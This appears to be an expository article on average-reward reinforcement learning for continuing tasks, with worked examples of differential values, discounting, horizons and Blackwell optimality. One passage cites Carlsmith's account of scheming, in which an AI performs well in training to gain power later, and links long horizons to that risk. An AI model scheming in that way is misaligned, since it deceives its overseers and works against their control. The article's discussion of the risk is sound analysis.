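# Average-reward and continuing-task reinforcement learning: what agents value when there are no episodes

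## What separates a continuing task from an episodic one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback on its actions. Much of the field works with episodes, which are stretches of interaction that end, after which the environment resets and the reward count starts again. Many real tasks, called continuing tasks, have no such end. A natural way to judge an agent in a continuing task is by the average reward it earns per time step over the long run. Average-reward reinforcement learning is the study of agents that pursue this objective.

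In a program that learns chess or one that learns to cool a data centre, the *agent* is the part that learns and chooses. Its *environment* is everything it cannot change at will (the opponent and the rules of chess, or the building, the weather and the server load). At every time step the agent observes a *state* (the position on the board, or the current temperatures and load), picks an *action* (a move, or a fan speed) and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. The cooling program might get a small negative number each minute for electricity used, and a large negative number if a rack of servers overheated.

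A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the total of future rewards, added up in some specified way, that the agent tries to maximize. A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. If a chess program receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it wins nine times in ten from some position and loses the tenth, that position has a value of 0.8 under its policy.

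In an episodic task the agent makes a series of fresh attempts, while in a continuing task it has one long lifetime. Chess is episodic because the board is reset after each game, and nothing that happened in one game affects the next, apart from what the program learned. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) lists controlling the temperature of a data centre, routing internet packets and managing warehouse stock as continuing tasks.

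### Three ways to add up reward

For a chess game of *n* moves, the return is a plain sum:

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

Most tasks involve chance, so the agent maximizes the expected value of this sum. The sum is finite because the game ends, and its expected value gives each policy a single score for comparison with others.

The same sum cannot rank controllers in the data centre. Suppose one controller loses 1 point a minute in electricity and another loses 2. The first is better, but both totals fall to minus infinity, so comparing them doesn't show this. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) treats such a limit as one that does not exist.

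The most popular repair is to shrink each reward for every step of delay:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If it is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the infinite sum is finite. With γ = 0.99, the controller that loses 1 point a minute has a return of −100 and the one that loses 2 has a return of −200, so the better controller has the higher return. But very distant rewards count for almost nothing. A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight, and one a thousand steps away keeps about 0.004 per cent.

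Sometimes the discount factor describes something real, such as an interest rate or the risk that someone switches the machine off. Dewanto and Gallagher show that if the interaction has a fixed chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step, whatever the agent does, then the expected plain sum of rewards up to that end exactly equals the discounted sum. A cooling program with γ = 0.99 therefore has the same problem to solve as one whose data centre shuts down for good after a hundred minutes on average. Discounting makes an endless task tractable by in effect giving it an end, which the designer has added if the real data centre has no such risk.

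The third objective adds no end. It divides the sum by the number of steps and lets that number grow:

the limit, as *n* grows without bound, of (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / *n*

The two controllers now have average rewards of −1 and −2. Howard studied average reward in 1960, in work on dynamic programming, because it stays finite when the sum of rewards does not. Naik and colleagues argue that, for continuing tasks, it is the proper counterpart to the sum of rewards over an episode, because it gives each policy a single number without anyone having to choose a γ.

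However, what happens in any finite stretch of time doesn't affect the average. A controller that overheats the servers for its first week and then runs perfectly forever has the same average reward as one that runs perfectly from the start. Telling them apart requires a second quantity, the differential value, which is the total by which rewards from a state onward exceed or fall short of the average.

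### What a reset changes

Whether a task is episodic depends partly on the world and partly on which rewards the designer counts. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, recommend the episodic form when someone can reset the environment, the conditions for a reset are known beforehand, and rewards after the reset do not matter. Rewards after a reset can still matter when the first two conditions hold.

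Wan and colleagues' experiments with simulated walking robots show how much this distinction matters. In the usual episodic version, a fall ends the episode and the robot can earn nothing more. They built a continuing version in which a fall subtracts 10 points, the simulator returns the robot to its start, and rewards keep accumulating. They trained the same algorithms on both versions and compared the resulting policies in the continuing one. The policies trained on the continuing version did better because their actions earned more reward, even though they fell more often. The robot's body and physics were the same in both versions, but counting the time after a fall was enough to make a more reckless gait better.

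The label on a task can therefore mislead in either direction. Some tasks have episodes so long that Naik and colleagues call them "episodic in name only". Conversely, cutting the data centre's log into days does not make the task episodic, because the heat in the building at midnight is still there a minute later. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for whether a boundary matters. It does if the agent or its learning process relies on a signal that marks it, or if the accompanying reset restores an earlier state, allows repeated practice from the same start, or wipes out the consequences of earlier actions. A reset can refill a resource that the agent used up, or remove the agent from a bad position that its own choices led to. If this happens without a signal, a stable world will look inconsistent to the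 agent, because an exhausted resource reappears for no visible reason.

### Continuing tasks and continual learning

A continuing task is a problem in which interaction never ends. The similar term "continual learning" describes a learner that keeps changing its behaviour in response to experience, both before and after deployment. Meinert and colleagues treat uninterrupted interaction and ongoing updates as separate requirements, and point out that neither implies the other.

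*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) calls a problem continual if none of the best agents ever stops learning. The definition starts with a fixed set of behaviours, called a basis, which might contain every policy that a particular neural network can express, one for each setting of its weights. A learning rule picks a member of the set after each new experience, as gradient descent picks new weights. An agent stops learning if it can reach a point after which it acts forever as one fixed member of the set would. The best agents are those that do best on a chosen measure of performance, which can be the average reward or the discounted sum of rewards.

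Abel and colleagues give the example of a set of small grid worlds that share a layout of squares but differ in their walls and rewards. At each step, the active world has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, and the agent isn't told which world it is in. They ran two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return of each action in each state, on ten such worlds. One version always adjusted its estimates by the same proportion in response to new experience. The other shrank that proportion to zero, and so settled on one policy. Across 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned the higher average reward, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

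Whether a problem counts as continual depends on which behaviours are in the basis. Suppose the basis also included a policy that works out from recent observations which world is active and acts accordingly. If that policy were optimal, an agent could settle on it for good, and the same ten worlds would no longer count as a continual problem. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence and reply that limits on memory and computation narrow the choice of basis in practice. That seems right, but it means the need for endless learning comes from a mismatch between a world and a learner's capacity, so a bigger learner may not have that need.

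Learning can either stop or continue in both episodic and continuing tasks. Checkers is episodic, and learning can stop because researchers have solved the game. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) observes that further learning cannot raise the solved program's win rate. The paper also describes Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit. The tool's training objective scores each suggestion with a single reward, so each suggestion is effectively a one-step episode. Learning continues, however, because people keep writing code unlike anything in the earlier data, so the company collects new responses from users and updates the model every one and a half to two hours.

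A simulated swimming robot in experiments by Wan and colleagues faces a continuing task in which learning could stop. It swims without any reset, and the physics never changes, so a good stroke would stay good. (None of the four algorithms they tried found a decent stroke in most of its runs, but the difficulty was in the search.) Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders faces a continuing task in which learning has to go on. Each match moves a driver across the city and so changes which matches are possible next, while demand shifts with the hour, the season and events such as concerts. According to Behdin and colleagues, the version that Lyft deployed in 2021 updates its estimates from the outcomes as they come in. The data centre could fit either case, depending on how far its equipment and load drift from what a fixed policy can handle.

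Cursor Tab, the most important case for what follows, shows that endless learning does not by itself give an agent a distant horizon. Its learning has no planned end, but the objective behind each update covers a single step.

The horizon of a task matters to an argument about deception. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training as a means to gain power later. A scheming AI needs a goal that extends beyond the period over which it is evaluated in training, which Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode, because an AI that cared only about results within that period would have no use for power that arrived after it. In chess, the end of the game seems the natural place for that period to stop. A task that never ends has no such stopping point, and an objective that counts all future reward might teach an agent to care about the far future directly.

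## What does a value function measure when nothing ends?

In a continuing task, the total of future rewards cannot rank states or policies. Average-reward methods replace it with the average reward, a single number for the whole policy, and the differential value, a separate number for each state. *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward* (Naik, 2024) describes them as the long-term and short-term components of an endless stream of rewards. Older work calls them the gain and the bias.

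*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example small enough to work by hand. An agent moves from state A to B to C and back to A, forever. It gets a reward of 3 for the step from A to B and nothing for the other two steps. The agent has no choices to make, so the only problem is to find the value of each state.

### The average and the excess over it

E denotes an expected value, the average over possible random outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A policy's average reward, r̄, is the long-run limit of its expected total reward divided by the number of steps. In the cycle, each lap takes three steps and gives a total reward of 3, so r̄ = 1. Weighting the reward in each state by the share of time the agent spends there gives the same result, (1/3)(3) + (1/3)(0) + (1/3)(0) = 1. We assume in this section that r̄ is the same from every starting state, which can be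 false when some actions are irreversible.

In most cases the differential value of a state *s* is a plain sum of excesses over the average:

v(s) = E[(R₁ − r̄) + (R₂ − r̄) + (R₃ − r̄) + …], starting from *s*

The two data-centre controllers that lose 1 and 2 points a minute both have a differential value of zero in every state, because each earns its average reward at every step. Ortner (2024) makes the same observation about any process with a constant reward in *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes*. Differential values therefore don't measure how good a policy is overall, and the first controller is better only in its average reward, r̄.

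Differential values capture what r̄ misses. If the controller loses a steady 1 point a minute, plus an extra 5,000 points from overheating the servers in its first week, its starting state has a differential value of −5,000. Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* that the differential value can be read as a "transient" reward, which the agent collects before the process reaches its steady state.

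### Why the cycle needs a second averaging

In the three-state cycle, the plain sum does not converge. Starting from A, the rewards differ from the average by +2, −1 and −1, and this pattern repeats, so the running total cycles through 2, 1 and 0 forever.

The plain sum fails to converge because the cycle is strictly periodic. An agent that starts in A is certain to be in A after 300 steps and in B after 301, so its starting point always affects where it is at a given step. Only the share of time it has spent in each state converges. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach*, prove that in such periodic processes these shares approach their long-run values with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps, even though the probabilities at single steps may never converge. If the agent sometimes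 paused for a step at C, its starting point would gradually stop affecting where it is, and the plain sum would converge.

The general definition, which Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, use, takes the average of the running totals:

v(s) = the limit, as *n* grows without bound, of (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ) / *n*

Here Gₖ is the expected excess over the first *k* steps from *s*. If the running totals do converge, their average converges to the same number, so this definition agrees with the plain sum wherever the plain sum exists. On the cycle it gives:

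| Start | Excess at each step | Running total | Differential value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2, −1, −1, … | 2, 1, 0, … | 1 |
| B | −1, −1, +2, … | −1, −2, 0, … | −1 |
| C | −1, +2, −1, … | −1, 1, 0, … | 0 |

These numbers measure how far ahead of the average pace an agent is, on average, at a random late step, given where it started. An agent that started in A is equally likely to be 2 points ahead, 1 point ahead, or level, so on average it is 1 point ahead. The difference between two differential values is, as Ortner puts it, the advantage in accumulated reward of one start over another. An agent that starts in A leads one that starts in B by 3 points at two of every three steps and is level with it at the third, so its average lead is 2 points.

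(*Reward Centering* itself defines differential values only by the plain sum, to keep the exposition simple, although its example is a case where that sum has no limit.)

### The Bellman equation

A learning agent cannot wait for an endless sum of rewards to finish, so it uses a Bellman equation, which relates the value of one state to the value of the next.

To derive the equation, take the expected excess over *k* steps from a state *s*. It consists of the excess on the first step plus the excess over the remaining *k* − 1 steps from the next state, *s′*. Now average both sides over *k* and let the range of *k* grow. The one missing step on the right makes no difference in the limit, so

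v(s) = E[R − r̄ + v(s′)]

The values from the table satisfy it:

- A: 3 − 1 + (−1) = 1
- B: 0 − 1 + 0 = −1
- C: 0 − 1 + 1 = 0

B has the lowest value because an agent there has the longest wait for its next payment.

For the best policy, the equation takes the maximum of its right-hand side over actions, and r̄ is now the highest average reward that any policy achieves. Since r̄ is the same for every action, it doesn't affect which action is best. The agent weighs the reward now against the value of the next state, so it should give up 1 point immediately to reach a state whose differential value is more than 1 point higher.

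The equation does not determine the values completely. If we add 100 to all three, making them 101, 99 and 100, both sides of every line rise by 100, so the new values also satisfy the equation. This does not work for the discounted equation, v(s) = E[R + γv(s′)]. With γ = 0.99, adding 100 to every value would raise the left side by 100 but the right side by only 99.

The gap arises because the cycle supplies only three equations for four unknowns, the three state values and r̄. Dewanto and colleagues find that there is one more unknown than there are equations for any number of states. Adding the three equations cancels every v and leaves 0 = 3 − 3r̄, so r̄ must be 1. (In a less regular process, the same cancellation works if each equation is first weighted by the share of time that the agent spends in its state.) With r̄ known, the equations determine the differences between the values,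 but not their common level. A is worth 2 more than B and 1 more than C. Dewanto and colleagues compare this to potential energy in physics, where a physicist can put the zero at sea level or on the laboratory floor.

The definition by running totals fixes the level of the values. Under it, they average to zero when each state is weighted by the proportion of time spent there, as 1, −1 and 0 do. Naik gives a short proof, based on the fact that an agent placed in the process at a random moment in the long run has an expected reward of exactly r̄ at every step, so its expected excess is zero. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states the general result that the Bellman equation and this zero-average condition together have exactly one solution, including for periodic processes.

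Adding the same constant to every state's value makes no difference to an agent that chooses actions by comparing the values of states under one policy. Wan and colleagues point out that most average-reward algorithms learn values with an unknown offset of this kind, which is harmless for this purpose. The offset matters when comparing two policies with the same average reward.

Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications*, gives an example of two policies with the same average reward but different differential values. From a middle state, an agent can take a left loop, with a reward of 2 on the way out and 0 on the way back, or a right loop, with a reward of 0 on the way out and 2 on the way back. Always going left and always going right both average a reward of 1 per step. But the middle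 state has a differential value of 0.5 under the first policy and −0.5 under the second, because the agent that goes left receives each reward one step sooner. Adding an arbitrary constant to either set of values would hide this difference.

### The same two quantities inside a discounted value

Discounting makes an endless total finite by a different route, but the result contains both r̄ and the differential value. Split each reward into r̄ and its excess over r̄. The discounted sum of the constant part is r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + …, which equals r̄/(1 − γ). The discounted sum of the excesses approaches the differential value as γ approaches 1. Therefore

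discounted value of *s* = r̄/(1 − γ) + v(s) + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1

Dewanto and Gallagher trace this formula to David Blackwell in 1962. In 1969 Arthur Veinott used the full version, in which the error is an infinite series in powers of (1 − γ)/γ. This is a Laurent series because it also includes a term with 1 − γ in the denominator.

In the cycle, an agent starting from A receives a reward of 3 immediately and every three steps after that, so the discounted value of A is 3/(1 − γ³). It receives the same rewards one step later from C and two steps later from B, so the value of C is γ times that of A, and the value of B is γ² times that of A.

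| γ | r̄/(1 − γ) | Discounted value of A | of B | of C | What remains for A after subtracting r̄/(1 − γ) | for B | for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.148 | 3.934 | 4.918 | 1.148 | −1.066 | −0.082 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.070 | 8.967 | 9.963 | 1.070 | −1.033 | −0.037 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 101.007 | 98.997 | 99.997 | 1.007 | −1.003 | −0.003 |

(The table that Naik and colleagues print has −1.01 for B and −0.01 for C in the last row, apparently because of a rounding slip.)

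After the subtraction, the values are close to 1, −1 and 0 even at γ = 0.8, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − γ. The common part grows from 5 at γ = 0.8 to 100 at γ = 0.99, where nearly all of each discounted value is the same for every state and has no bearing on which state is better. Schneckenreither describes a small grid world in which the best policy averages 7 points a step. At γ = 0.99, every state there has a common part of 700, and an agent has to find the better action from small differences on top of it. For this reason, some learning algorithms subtract an estimate of the average reward from each reward.

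Some authors use the formula as a definition. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) defines the differential value under optimal behaviour as the limit, as γ approaches 1, of the discounted value minus r̄/(1 − γ). This definition handles periodic processes without averaging running totals. For state A of the cycle, the difference is exactly (2 + γ)/(1 + γ + γ²), which approaches 1.

Although their formulas differ, discounted values with γ very near 1 and the differential values of the average-reward approach therefore give almost the same differences between states. With a smaller γ, the error term can be large enough to change which state looks better.

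### What a cut-off changes

Stopping the cycle after a fixed number of steps makes it an episodic task. The value of a state is then the sum of the rewards still to come, with nothing subtracted or discounted.

| Steps left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total from A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total from B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total from C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

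No single number per state can summarize this table. A is worth 3 with three steps left and 6 with four. C is worth as much as A with two steps left, and 3 points less with one. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (2021) concludes that any method for tasks with a fixed length has to work out a different value function for each time step. The best action can depend on the time left as well, whereas *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) recalls that on an infinite horizon some policy that ignores the clock is always among the best. (A chess position needs no step counter because the rules end the game when the position itself is final.)

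An agent that cannot tell how much time is left has to give a state the same value early and late in an episode. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained two versions of a standard algorithm to balance a simulated pole for 1,000 steps. The version that received the remaining time as an input learned that the value of a balanced pole falls steadily as the end approaches. For the other version, the same balanced pole was followed by many rewards early in the episode and few late in it, so it slowly learned one constant value in between.

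The Bellman equation gives an exact link between the episodic totals and the differential values. Applying it once for each of *h* remaining steps, and rearranging, gives

total over *h* steps from *s* = h × r̄ + v(s) − E[v(the state at the cut-off)]

For example, an agent that starts from A with four steps left finishes in B, and the formula gives 4 + 1 − (−1) = 6, as in the table. The first two terms describe a straight line whose slope is the average reward and whose starting height is the differential value. Dewanto and colleagues describe the total as oscillating around this line. The oscillation continues forever in the cycle, but in an aperiodic process the total converges to the line.

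The last term, which matters most for the argument about horizons, is the value of the state the agent ends in. The episodic total leaves this value out, so an agent that maximizes that total has no reason to finish in a good state and will accept a terrible one for any extra reward before the cut-off.

Pardo and colleagues built a simple task, called Last Moment, in which the best policy depends on whether there is a time limit. The agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay for no reward or jump into a trap. It earns 1 point for jumping but loses 1 point for every step it spends in the trap, and it can never leave. With a fixed time limit, the best policy is to stay until the final step and then jump. Without a limit, an agent that maximizes its average reward would never jump, because it would then lose 1 point a step forever.

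The same thing happened in a more realistic simulation. A one-legged hopping robot that could observe its remaining time learned to hop forward efficiently, then throw itself forward as time ran out. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". The dive added distance, and the episode ended before the robot could fall.

### A total still to come, and a lead over business as usual

In a task that never ends, a differential value measures how much more or less reward an agent will collect than if it kept earning at its average rate, whereas an episodic value measures the total reward still to come.

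Differential value can equal expected total reward. Suppose that after a game of chess the program stays in a final state forever and receives no further reward. Its long-run average reward is zero, so there is nothing to subtract, and a position from which it expects to score 0.8 has a differential value of 0.8. Dewanto and colleagues note this equality for any process that ends in a state with no further reward.

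Episodic and differential values can favour different choices once the program plays game after game and counts its reward per move. Suppose it averages 0.01 a move. In the current game it can steer towards a position from which it expects to score 0.8 after 60 more moves, or towards one from which it expects 0.7 after 20. An episodic agent compares 0.8 with 0.7 and takes the slower, surer win. Differential values subtract what the program would earn at its average rate over the same number of moves, which is 0.6 for the slow position and 0.2 for the quick one. This leaves 0.2 for the slow position and 0.5 for the quick one. (Both also lead to a fresh game, which adds the same amount to each.) An agent that uses differential values therefore takes the quicker finish and starts the next game sooner.

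When this agent values a position, it subtracts its own average reward for each move. If the program improved until it averaged 0.02 a move, the same two positions would have values of −0.4 and 0.3. The first would have gone from better than usual to worse than usual, although the expected result of the game had not changed.

A differential value can also stay small even though it sums over every later step, since a step contributes only if the starting state makes its expected reward differ from the average. Ortner gives a bound on the total effect. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap in value between the best and worst states is at most the longest expected travel time from any state to any other. An agent in the worst state can reach the best one within that time on average, and it falls behind by at most 1 point a step on the way. If an agent can get from any state to any other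 in ten steps on average, the values of any two states therefore differ by at most 10 points.

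## How far into the future does an average-reward agent look?

An average-reward agent compares policies over an endless future, without discounting later rewards. But when it compares two states under one policy, most of the difference usually comes from the near future, because the effect of the starting state wears off. These two horizons can differ greatly. An agent whose state values depend almost entirely on the next ten steps can still accept a loss of reward that takes a hundred thousand steps to recover.

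### How long a state goes on mattering

Suppose a machine has two states, a good one with a reward of 1 per step and a bad one with a reward of 0. At each step it switches states with probability 0.1. In the long run it spends half its time in each state, so its average reward is 0.5 per step.

If the machine is in the good state with probability *p* now, it will be in the good state at the next step with probability 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), which equals 0.5 + 0.8(*p* − 0.5). The probability's distance from one half therefore shrinks by a fifth at every step. For a machine that starts in the good state, the distances are 0.5, 0.4, 0.32 and so on. The machine's expected reward exceeds the average by these same amounts, so the differential value of the good state is their sum, 0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5. By symmetry, the differential value of the bad state is −2.5.

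The gap between the states is 5 points, the sum of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …. The first ten steps contribute 4.46 of those points, or 89 per cent. Rewards are not discounted, so a point earned at step 1,000 counts as much as one earned now, but by then both machines have practically the same chance of earning it.

The factor of 0.8 works in this sum just as a discount factor would, except that it comes from the machine and not from a designer's choice. A machine that switches less often has a longer memory of where it started:

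| Probability of staying put | Gap between the two states | Steps that supply 90% of the gap | Mixing time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 114 | 35 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 1,151 | 347 |

The last column gives the mixing time, which is how long it takes before the current state almost stops affecting the probabilities of future states. The effect never disappears completely, so a definition needs a threshold. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) defines the mixing time as the first step at which, for every starting state, the absolute differences between the state probabilities and their long-run values add up to at most one half.

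With γ = 0.99, discounting only reduces the gap in value between the first machine's states from 5 points to 4.81. For the machine that stays in the same state with probability 0.999, the same γ reduces the gap from 500 points to 83, because most of that gap comes from rewards far enough in the future to be heavily discounted.

If every policy mixes quickly, the gap in differential value between the best and worst states under the best policy is small. Zurek and Chen cite a proof that, for rewards between 0 and 1, this gap is at most eight times the longest mixing time of any policy. A small gap does not require fast mixing, though. The three-state cycle from the previous section never mixes, yet its differential values are at most 2 points apart.

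### What an endless objective will pay for

Suppose a program cooling a data centre can recalibrate its equipment. This takes 1,000 minutes, during which the program loses an extra point a minute. Afterwards it earns 0.01 points a minute more than before, forever.

Recalibrating changes the total reward over *n* minutes by −1,000 + 0.01(*n* − 1,000), or 0.01*n* − 1,010. The average reward per minute therefore changes by 0.01 − 1,010/*n*. The second term approaches zero as *n* grows, so the long-run average rises by 0.01 and an average-reward agent recalibrates.

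An episodic agent maximizes the total reward over its episode. That total rises only if 0.01*n* is more than 1,010, so the episode has to last longer than 101,000 minutes, about ten weeks.

For a discounting agent, the loss is 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹⁹⁹ = (1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − γ). The benefit starts 1,000 steps later and is worth 0.01γ¹⁰⁰⁰/(1 − γ). The benefit exceeds the loss when 1.01γ¹⁰⁰⁰ > 1, which requires γ to exceed about 0.99999005. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), must therefore be longer than about 100,500 steps.

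| γ | Effective horizon | Discounted cost | Discounted benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 100.0 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 632 | 3.7 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 952 | 90 |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 995.0 | 990.0 |

Even the agent in the last row declines, by a margin of 5 points.

(The effective horizon is a rough scale and not a wall. If every step pays the same, the steps within it supply about 63 per cent of the discounted sum. Dewanto and Gallagher give a formula for the number of steps that fixes the sum to any chosen accuracy. With γ = 0.99, it takes 459 steps to get within 1 per cent of the largest possible sum.)

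The two finite thresholds depend on the size of the benefit. If recalibration added only 0.0001 points a minute, an episode would have to last more than ten million minutes to justify it. The average-reward agent would still recalibrate, as it would for any lasting gain, however small.

An agent whose state values are finite can still give great weight to the distant future, because the lasting gain is in the average reward and not in the state values. Under the best policy, the average is 0.01 above its old level. Each of the 1,000 minutes of recalibration earns 1.01 points less than this new average, so the old equipment has a differential value 1,010 points below that of the recalibrated equipment. If the program delays the work by one minute, it earns 0.01 less than the new average in that minute and still faces the same 1,010-point loss afterward. Starting now is therefore better by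 0.01. The agent compares only one step and the state that follows, but the average it subtracts is taken over all future rewards.

### Delay and cost drop out of the average

That difference of 0.01 is in the differential value. The long-run average is the same whether the program waits a minute or a million years before recalibrating. The program can therefore put off the work at any minute without lowering that average, but if it puts it off forever, it loses the whole benefit.

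A policy that starts the recalibration with probability one in a billion each minute has the same average reward as one that starts it immediately. If the probability is exactly zero, the average is 0.01 lower, so an arbitrarily small change in the policy makes the objective jump. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that the average reward is in general not a continuous function of the policy, which can hamper methods that improve a policy by many small adjustments.

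Likewise, the size of the loss does not affect the long-run average. If recalibrating lost the agent a million points a minute instead of one, the total loss would be a billion points, and a billion divided by an ever larger number of minutes still approaches zero. An agent that maximizes only the average would accept that loss to gain 0.01 points a minute. If two methods of recalibration led to the same benefit, it would have no reason to choose the one that lost fewer points.

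The problem is most extreme when a designer models an episodic task as an endless one by adding a final state that gives zero reward forever. Every policy then has an average reward of zero. Dewanto and Gallagher call the average "underselective" in such cases, because a chess program that loses every game has the same average reward as one that wins.

They also argue that when every policy keeps returning to every state, no criterion needs to be more selective than the average. A world with two states is a counterexample. In state X the agent chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of 0.9 and leads to state Y half the time, and the second gives 0.75 and leads to Y a quarter of the time. Otherwise the agent stays in X. State Y gives no reward and always leads back to X. The first action yields a total reward of 1.8 in an average round trip of three steps, and the second yields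 3 in an average round trip of five. Both policies therefore average 0.6 per step, and both keep returning to both states, but the first policy's differential values are higher by 0.08 in each state.

### Finer criteria

*Bias optimality* selects, from the policies with the highest average reward, one whose differential value is highest in every state. ("Bias" is the older name for the differential value.) This removes the indifference described above. Each minute of delay before recalibrating lowers the differential value by 0.01, so a bias-optimal program starts at once. It also uses whichever of two equally effective methods loses less reward.

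Two policies can still tie even if one gets its reward sooner. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a world of three states in which two policies each collect 2 points in total before reaching a final state that gives no reward. Suppose that one policy gets both points on its first step and the other gets one point on each of its first two steps. Both have an average reward of zero and a differential value of 2. Their discounted values are 2 and 1 + γ. The difference, 1 − γ, is positive for every γ below 1 but approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

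Arthur Veinott's solution, from 1969, was to magnify such differences before taking the limit. He defined a series of criteria, numbered *n* = −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on. A policy is *n-discount optimal* if, for every starting state and every rival policy,

the limit, as γ approaches 1, of (its discounted value − the rival's discounted value) / (1 − γ)ⁿ

is zero or more.

With *n* = −1, the formula multiplies the difference in discounted values by 1 − γ. A discounted value is roughly r̄/(1 − γ) plus the differential value, so only the difference in average reward remains in the limit. With *n* = 0, the formula uses the difference unscaled. If the average rewards differ, the limit is infinite and the policy with the higher average wins. If they are equal, the limit is the difference in differential values, so the criterion is bias optimality. With *n* = 1, the formula divides the difference by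 1 − γ. In the example of the 2 points, the difference is 1 − γ, so the result is 1 and the policy that collects them sooner wins.

The criteria compare policies using the terms of the Laurent series for the discounted value, much as alphabetical order compares words letter by letter. A later term matters only if all the earlier terms are equal, and each increase in *n* adds one more term. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, 2025) describes the family as running from average reward at *n* = −1 to Blackwell optimality at *n* = ∞.

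A *Blackwell-optimal policy* is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. It satisfies all of Veinott's infinitely many criteria, but they don't all need to be checked. According to *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026), a policy is already Blackwell optimal if it is *n*-discount optimal for *n* equal to the number of states minus two. In the three-state world, this means *n* = 1, the criterion that broke the tie.

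These refinements break ties between policies with the same average reward, but the average still takes priority. A Blackwell-optimal program avoids pointless delay and unnecessary losses, but it will still give up a billion points for a permanent gain of 0.01 a minute, because the discounted gain exceeds the loss when γ is close enough to 1. Anyone who wants an agent to refuse that trade has to give it a finite horizon or a different reward.

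### How close to 1 is close enough?

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a version of the argument. For a fixed policy and starting state, the discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is therefore also such a ratio, and unless it is zero everywhere, it crosses zero only a finite number of times as γ goes from 0 to 1. There are finitely many policies that choose a definite action in each state, so there is a last crossing before 1. After that crossing, the order of any two policies' values no longer changes, so a policy that is best there stays best as γ approaches 1.

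The order can change many times before that point. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, an agent makes a single choice among three actions and then goes through a fixed sequence of rewards:

| Action | Rewards in order | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0, 6, −8 | 6γ − 8γ² |
| Third | 0, 8/3, −16/9 | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² |

The first action is best when γ is below 1/4. Between 1/4 and 1/2 the second action is best, because the agent gives weight to the 6 points but not enough to the loss that follows. Above 1/2 the first action is best again, though the third action ties with it at exactly 3/4. So a longer horizon can make an agent's choice worse before making it better. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the better of two policies can switch any number of times, at any chosen values of γ.

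In this example, only the first action is Blackwell optimal, and it is optimal for every γ from 1/2 up. Many authors took a threshold of this kind to be the critical discount factor, but solving the problem with a γ above it does not guarantee a Blackwell-optimal policy. With γ = 3/4, a programmer may get the third action, which ties with the first at that value. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the lowest level above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. Here it is 3/4. For the data centre, if the only choice is whether to recalibrate, it is about 0.99999005, the same figure as before.

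### What the critical discount factor depends on

The discount factor γ that an agent needs to prefer the larger average reward depends partly on how long its actions take to have consequences. Naik and colleagues use an endless task in which the agent repeatedly chooses between going left for an immediate reward of 1 and going right for a reward of 2 after five steps. If both loops take five steps and the reward of 2 arrives on the last one, going right is better when 2γ⁴ > 1, or when γ is above about 0.84. If the loops take 500 steps, γ must exceed about 0.9986, which gives an effective horizon of more than 700 steps. Naik and colleagues also relate the critical value of γ to the longest mixing time in the task.

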